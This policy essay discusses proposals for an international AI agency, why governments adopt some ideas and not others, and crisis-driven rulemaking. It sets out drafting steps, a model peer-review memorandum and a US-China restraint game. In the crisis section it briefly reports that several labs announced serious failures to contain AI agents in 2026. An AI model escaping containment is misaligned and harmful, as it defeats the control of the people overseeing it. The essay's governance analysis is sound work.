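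The cybercrime talks offer supporters some encouragement. The United States voted against opening them but later took part because a treaty was going to be written anyway and it wanted to influence the result. It might likewise join AI talks it had opposed if enough countries voted for a mandate. Interest in AI has grown, with 128 of 194 speakers raising it in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier. But many of the 2026 speakers were asking for access to the technology, and countries that want AI data centres may not vote to have them inspected.

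American officials oppose an agency because they think global rules would slow their companies and help China, and because they expect it to acquire more powers over time. Their expectation about its powers is realistic, as the IAEA's later work on nuclear security shows. Their worry about China assumes that China would break the rules while American companies kept them, which verification is supposed to detect. On present evidence, inspectors would notice a large undeclared data centre but might miss a secret training run in a declared one, so the worry has some basis until better verification hardware exists.

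Sceptics also point to distrust. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought the United States and China might begin to cooperate through limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could delay even these. Kelly and colleagues see the incident line as a reason to build a habit of talking before the first crisis. On this view an agency is premature, and governments should first find out whether two of them can use such a line.

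Supporters of an agency can reply that governments have been advised since 2018 to start with small steps that would prepare for larger ones, yet in 2026 the leading powers had still not agreed on which incidents to report. The hardware that would make inspections trustworthy may not be ready until the 2030s, and manufacturers have little reason to develop it unless governments show that they will use it. Waiting for the technology before negotiating could therefore delay both the technology and the negotiations. A mandate limited to verification methods would avoid some of the dispute, because engineers from rival states could test each other's tools without either government accepting any rules about its own models.

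The remaining objection concerns what the 21 countries could do without the United States. They could open an agency for volunteers, as the IAEA did in its early years, and sign up developers on their own territory, which in practice would be mostly smaller companies. They could also refuse to buy models from laboratories that did not submit to inspection, but they depend on American models more than American developers depend on any one of these countries. The Commerce Department's order in June, after which Anthropic switched off two models worldwide, showed that Washington can cut off access to such models at any time.

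## How researchers can design proposals for the drafting stage

The 21-country call of September 2026 fits on one page and contains no draft articles. If governments ever agree to negotiate an agency, somebody will have to write those articles quickly. The best-known papers of 2018 to 2023 describe institutions but contain little legal text that drafters could copy. To make the next proposal more useful, researchers need some idea of why governments took up some parts of the earlier ones and not others.

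### Why governments took up some ideas

Political scientists have two well-known theories about how proposals become policy, neither developed for AI. In a 1984 study of health and transport policy in Washington, John Kingdon argued that policy changes when officials see a problem, specialists have a solution ready, and the politics are favourable, at the same time. He called these moments policy windows. They close quickly, so the solution has to exist beforehand. It also has to look workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who will vote on it.

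In 1992, Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem and what to do about it. Governments turn to these experts when uncertain, and the experts' influence lasts longest when some of them take government jobs.

The two theories and the record since 2018 suggest five explanations for an idea's success: it requires governments to give up little sovereignty, an agency is ready to do the work, it fits in one clause, its authors can reach the drafters, or a crisis makes it urgent. Each explanation fits only some cases.

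The UN Panel supports the sovereignty explanation, since no government had to admit an inspector or change a law. Governments give up even less when they announce a policy they already intend to follow. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes an understanding of this kind between American and Chinese leaders on limiting the role of AI. The two sides negotiated the timing and context of the announcement, but not compliance. The EU's AI Act is a counterexample, because 27 governments let the European Commission evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers. But they had long allowed the Commission to police competition, so the further loss of sovereignty may have seemed small.

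The American testing institute is a good case for the **ready agency**. It began inside NIST, which already tested software, and the work survived a change of president. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* reports that the work has narrowed to cybersecurity and alignment, where officials see a threat to national security. Karen Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, notes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026) that the government has renamed the institute twice but left it in the Commerce Department. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

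The readiness of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) did not lead governments to build their AI testing there. The OPCW has 193 member states, a legally binding verification system and, since March 2026, a report on how AI affects its field. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* considers its expertise the most relevant of any international body's.

Governments may not adopt a proposal even if it fits in one clause. A compute threshold is that short, and the figure of 10²⁶ operations appeared in an executive order, a vetoed bill and then a state law. But no government adopted a rule that halves the figure every year, which would be just as easy to draft in one clause.

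**Access to drafters** helps explain California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom's office presented as building on the report of an expert group he had commissioned. But access wasn't enough for OpenAI's proposed agency, since an OpenAI executive sat on the UN advisory body that declined to recommend one. This may be because experts are persuasive when they agree, as Haas's theory holds, and fewer than half of the experts in the UN's 2024 survey were concerned that AI would act autonomously in unintended ways during the next 18 months.

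A crisis explains little of what governments did before 2026. They adopted compute thresholds and created testing institutes and the UN Panel without an AI disaster, although the release of ChatGPT in 2022 had alarmed many officials. A crisis better explains what happened in June 2026, when a warning about one model's safeguards led the Commerce Department to restrict two Anthropic models, less than two weeks after President Trump had kept government review voluntary.

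The following table applies all five explanations to five ideas:

| Idea | Low cost to sovereignty | Agency ready | Fits in one clause | Authors close to officials | Crisis beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Adopted |
| National testing institutes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No | Adopted |
| UN Panel | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Adopted |
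| Certification with trade bans | No | No | No | Partly | No | Not adopted |
| International inspectorate | No | No | No | Yes | Only by 2026 | Not adopted |

Only the sovereignty column matches the result in every row, but this is weak evidence because five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways and five rows can show at most five of them. Both failures also lacked a ready agency and a short clause, so the table can't show which of the three conditions mattered most. Anyone who fills in such a table already knows the results, which may bias them toward rating the successful ideas as undemanding. The cases may also have influenced each other, since California's legislators could have copied their number from President Biden's order.

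Timing also makes a proposal's success or failure harder to explain. Canada and France's 2018 plan for an international panel of experts required little of governments, but the United States vetoed it at the G7. The UN approved a similar panel without a vote in 2025. Early drafts of the laws and interviews with their drafters would help more than adding another case to the table. Until somebody collects them, a researcher should prefer advice that is easy to follow and does little harm if the theory behind it is wrong.

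### What a crisis can change

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) put the most emphasis on crises in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British think tank Chatham House. They consider binding coordination nearly impossible at present because the United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, and so has no incentive to accept international limits, while China cannot accept outside access to confidential models. They expect rapid progress only when doing nothing becomes too damaging, and they examined three past crises to see what governments do at that point.

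The 2008 financial crisis produced the most institutional change. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, and central banks, finance ministries and the G20 were already in place to act. Governments created the Financial Stability Board out of a weaker forum and agreed on stricter capital rules. Regulators now score large banks, and any bank that scores above a threshold automatically gets closer supervision and has to hold more capital.

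In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

The COVID-19 pandemic did far more damage than either but led to few lasting international institutions. Governments disputed its origin and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not enforce its rules.

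Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if the problem is undeniable, all major powers suffer about equally, the field has respected technical experts, and an institution is already in place. They drew these conditions from the same three cases, which they had picked for variety, so those cases can't also be used to test the conditions.

The events of summer 2026 provide a rough test. By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The problem was hard to deny, and cybersecurity experts understood it. But the harm was uneven, most of the systems came from American companies, and no international body had jurisdiction. WannaCry is therefore the closest match, which would suggest national measures with little international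 change.

So far the prediction has held up fairly well. Six American companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes the White House's agreement with the companies as voluntary and a step towards self-regulation. Internationally, the summer was followed by appeals and an incident channel between Washington and Beijing that still has no published rules.

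A government without a plan will use whatever powers it already has. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) attributes the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models to the lack of proportionate remedies and a standard process for judging security risks. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend drafting treaties in advance. For example, an American-led draft to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases whose use the Montreal Protocol had encouraged, was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

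Wilkinson and colleagues recommend fixing a draft's scope and functions early, dividing the rest into modules that suit different emergencies, and relying on existing enforcement bodies. Countries also have a reason to take part before a crisis. After the 2008 financial crisis, poorer countries had to live with new financial rules they had little say in. Wilkinson and colleagues call their whole approach "second-best" because they would rather governments acted before a disaster.

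### Eight steps from a design to a text

The following procedure doesn't depend on any one of the five explanations. A researcher could carry out most of it in a few weeks.

1. List the functions in order of importance. Negotiators nearly always cut something, and an unranked list leaves them free to keep whatever is easiest.

2. Name a body, a budget and a legal instrument for each function. Salaries are a good test of whether the budget is realistic. According to AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The series also warns against copying the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment, which drives experienced people away.

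3. Write the clause itself, including its definitions. Critics will read it line by line anyway, as Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, did with OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for an American law. The clause should also say who settles the details later. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that the way California carries out its frontier AI law will affect AI governance around the world.

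4. Attach a revision rule to any number. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found compute thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP in proposals for international agreements, a ten-thousandfold difference. One proposal has the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review its threshold. Delegates at such a meeting might still fail to agree, so the rule should say what happens then.

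5. State the smallest coalition that works. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) expected February's summit in New Delhi to be too crowded to produce a meaningful agreement. Chatham House advised working out solutions in smaller settings and using large gatherings to expand them.

6. Say what the design does if a leading state leaves. President Trump ended the American reporting duty with one signature. Contacts that never depended on a leader's support may last longer. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* points out that climate cooperation between the two countries shrank once leaders withdrew their backing, whereas an AI dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University has held twelve rounds since 2019.

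7. Specify which losses would make the remainder useless. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* does something similar for American law by setting out the minimum conditions that a federal framework must meet. Supporters then know when to oppose a weakened text that still carries the proposal's name.

8. Keep a fuller version ready for a crisis, with a trigger that officials would believe. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a suggestion by a researcher named Righetti, who would start from the evidence that would convince policymakers and work backwards to a test. A model that answers biology questions well may be harmless. A controlled trial in which it helped beginners to make a biological weapon would be much harder to dismiss.

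### Certification rewritten as peer review

The 2023 plan to certify countries and shut uncertified ones out of certified markets is a useful example because governments adopted so little of it. A few willing states could still keep its most important function, an outside check on whether a country's AI oversight works, by reviewing each other.

Governments already do this in other fields. In the OECD's Working Group on Bribery, two members lead the examination of a third, and the country under examination cannot veto the report. FATF members began evaluating each other in the early 1990s, but FATF published its first list of uncooperative countries only in 2000, so governments can start with a review that carries no penalties and add them later.

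| Function, most important first | Body | Money | Legal instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a country's oversight works | Reviewers from two other participating states | Each state pays its own reviewers | Memorandum between governments |
| Set a minimum standard | The heads of the national AI safety institutes | Existing budgets | Annex to the memorandum |
| Make it costly to fall short | None; the reviewers publish their report | None | The memorandum's rule on publication |
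| Help countries with weak regulators | A small office in one of the institutes | Shared fund | Annual budget annex |

A memorandum is not legally binding, but ministers can usually sign one without asking parliament to ratify it. Its central article might read:

> **Article 4. Review of national oversight.** (1) Every two years, reviewers from two other participating states shall examine whether each participating state can test frontier AI models sold on its territory, require developers to correct serious faults, and report serious incidents to the other participants within 72 hours. (2) Two states shall not review each other in the same two-year cycle. (3) The reviewers may inspect the national institute's test records and interview its staff. They shall publish their report within 90 days. The state under review may attach a reply but may not delay or alter the report. (4) In this Article,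 a frontier AI model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or any other model that two participating institutes designate because of its measured capabilities. The participants shall confirm or replace the FLOP figure by 1 March 2028 and every twelve months after that. If they miss a date, the figure lapses and only designated models count as frontier AI models. (5) Any state may join without a vote once it has named a testing institute, supplied two qualified reviewers and agreed to a first review within twelve months.

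Under the revision rule in paragraph 4, the figure would lapse on a known date if officials did not revise it, and the participants would then have to rely on their institutes' judgment. The EU's threshold, by contrast, stays in force if officials do nothing. If the institutes were slow, a dangerous model could go uncovered for a while, so they would need to keep a list of designated models from the start.

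Paragraph 2 is meant to stop two governments from trading favourable reports, but it also determines the smallest possible coalition. If *n* states take part and each needs two reviewers, a cycle requires 2*n* reviewing assignments. Each pair of states can supply only one assignment, because two states may not both review each other, and there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Four states need eight assignments but form only six pairs, while five need ten and form exactly ten. Five states are therefore enough, but if one left, the remaining four could not follow the rule. With six, one could leave and the rest could still follow it.

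Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya signed the September call and have institutes in the international network, so they would need two partners. Because none of the four hosts a major frontier developer, the reviews could continue even if the United States or China refused to join. The US government could still tell its companies not to cooperate. The institutes would then have to test the versions that any customer can buy, and the reviewers would report that their access was poor.

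The cost depends mainly on whom the states hire. Twelve full-time reviewers at the top of the IAEA and OPCW pay range would cost $1.56 million a year, or $260,000 for each of six states. At $500,000 per reviewer, the low end of pay for senior frontier engineers, they would cost $6 million a year, or $1 million per state. The states could save money by lending each other staff from their institutes, but those staff would have less time to test models.

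Paragraph 3 prevents the state under review from blocking the report and gives reviewers access to test records. The rest of the proposal would be useless if either protection were lost. If states could block reports, only flattering ones would appear, and without test records, reviewers could assess only what a government said about itself. Paragraph 3 will probably be the hardest to negotiate, since developers may have given the institutes information in confidence. Supporters could accept a longer cycle or a smaller fund, but they should reject any draft that omits paragraph 3.

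Peer review would achieve much less than certification was meant to, even if governments kept every clause. In the earlier invented example of certification, meeting the standards cost a country $1.2 billion a year, and staying out cost it $2.1 billion once certified countries bought 70% of its exports. Under peer review, the country would lose no trade by staying out. It could also join, ignore the standards and accept a bad report, unless avoiding the embarrassment was worth more than $1.2 billion a year to it.

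The reviewers would also have no authority over the places where companies train frontier models, and they could not declare a model safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that tests cannot yet serve as certification. A good report would show only that a government could test models and act on the results.

The fuller version would be a protocol to the same memorandum, drafted alongside it. Its first module could end government purchases of models whose developers refuse testing, and its second could restrict the sale of those models. A third could restore the 2023 plan's import bans against countries that fail their reviews. Each module would need its own trigger, and the participants would have to update the protocol whenever they revised the memorandum, so that it was current when they needed it.

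### The case for ambitious proposals

Almost every change that made certification easier to accept also removed a reason to comply with it. Critics of cautious design can argue that researchers should leave these concessions to diplomats, because a diplomat can get something in return for dropping trade penalties, while a researcher who deletes them beforehand gets nothing.

The events of 2024 to 2026 also support the critics' view that researchers should not judge ideas only by what governments will accept at the time. In 2024 the UN advisory body declined to recommend an agency for standards and verification, but two years later leaders of 21 countries asked for an institution with both functions. Because researchers had kept publishing designs for one in the meantime, governments had more of them to consider. Kingdon had observed the same thing in Washington, where advocates often spent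 years getting officials used to an idea before there was a chance to adopt it.

An ambitious proposal can also change what is feasible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. It finds that many agreements appear verifiable without speculative technology, although some would need major investment in equipment. Few companies or governments will pay for that equipment unless someone has described an agreement that needs it.

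An ambitious proposal can still be specific. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It, would oblige states to help prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere, which is very far from current policy. But it is written as treaty articles, with notes on precedents such as the protocol that bans blinding laser weapons, so a drafter could use it more readily than many milder papers.

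The main counterargument is historical. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It also warns that some restrictions on advanced AI may be impossible to verify by technical means. Even so, it suggests reconsidering an international monopoly, an idea from the early nuclear era, instead of concluding that researchers should ask for less. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring but could require states to give up some sovereignty.

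A two-part proposal by the law scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly depends on the most difficult coalition of all, the United States and China. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* adds that limits on development and deployment can be verified, reported and independently audited. The website *Just Security* published the two parts on 17 and 18 November 2026.

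By the eight steps above, the most important function is the restraint itself, and the smallest coalition has two members. If either country left, the other would lose its reason to hold back, and only the reporting and audits might continue under national law. The model can't work without verification, and a simple invented game shows how good that verification would have to be.

Suppose each government values the outcome at 3 if both hold back and at 1 if both race. A government that races alone gets 4, and one that holds back alone gets 0. Without inspections, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Now suppose that inspectors catch a secret racer with probability *d*, early enough that both end up racing. Cheating is then worth:

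4 × (1 − *d*) + 1 × *d* = 4 − 3*d*

Holding back is worth 3, so it is the better choice once *d* is above one third. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch cheats more than 78% of the time. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain the more each side expects to gain from superintelligence. Current inspection methods might catch a third of cheats at large declared data centres, but nobody has shown that they could catch 78% when developers hide their work.

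The immediate obstacle is President Trump's opposition to global rules, which he repeated in China the day after the second part appeared. American and Chinese researchers are still working on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese and Western authors, examines how far the two governments could cooperate on verification. José Jaime Villalobos, who had worked on the 2023 certification plan, co-wrote the paper.

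On balance, a researcher should publish the cautious and ambitious versions of a proposal together, with the cautious text as the agreement and the ambitious one as its protocol. The cautious text gives willing ministers something they can sign this year. If it were published alone, though, it could become permanent, which Cihon and colleagues feared when they warned that a badly designed body might be worse than none.

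The first text's amendment rule determines whether the protocol can come into force. If amendments require unanimity, any one of the six founders can block the stronger powers forever. If they require two-thirds, four founders can adopt them, though the other two might leave. If they left, the peer-review scheme would have too few members to meet its own rule on reviewers, so the founders should recruit at least one more state before trying to adopt the stronger powers.
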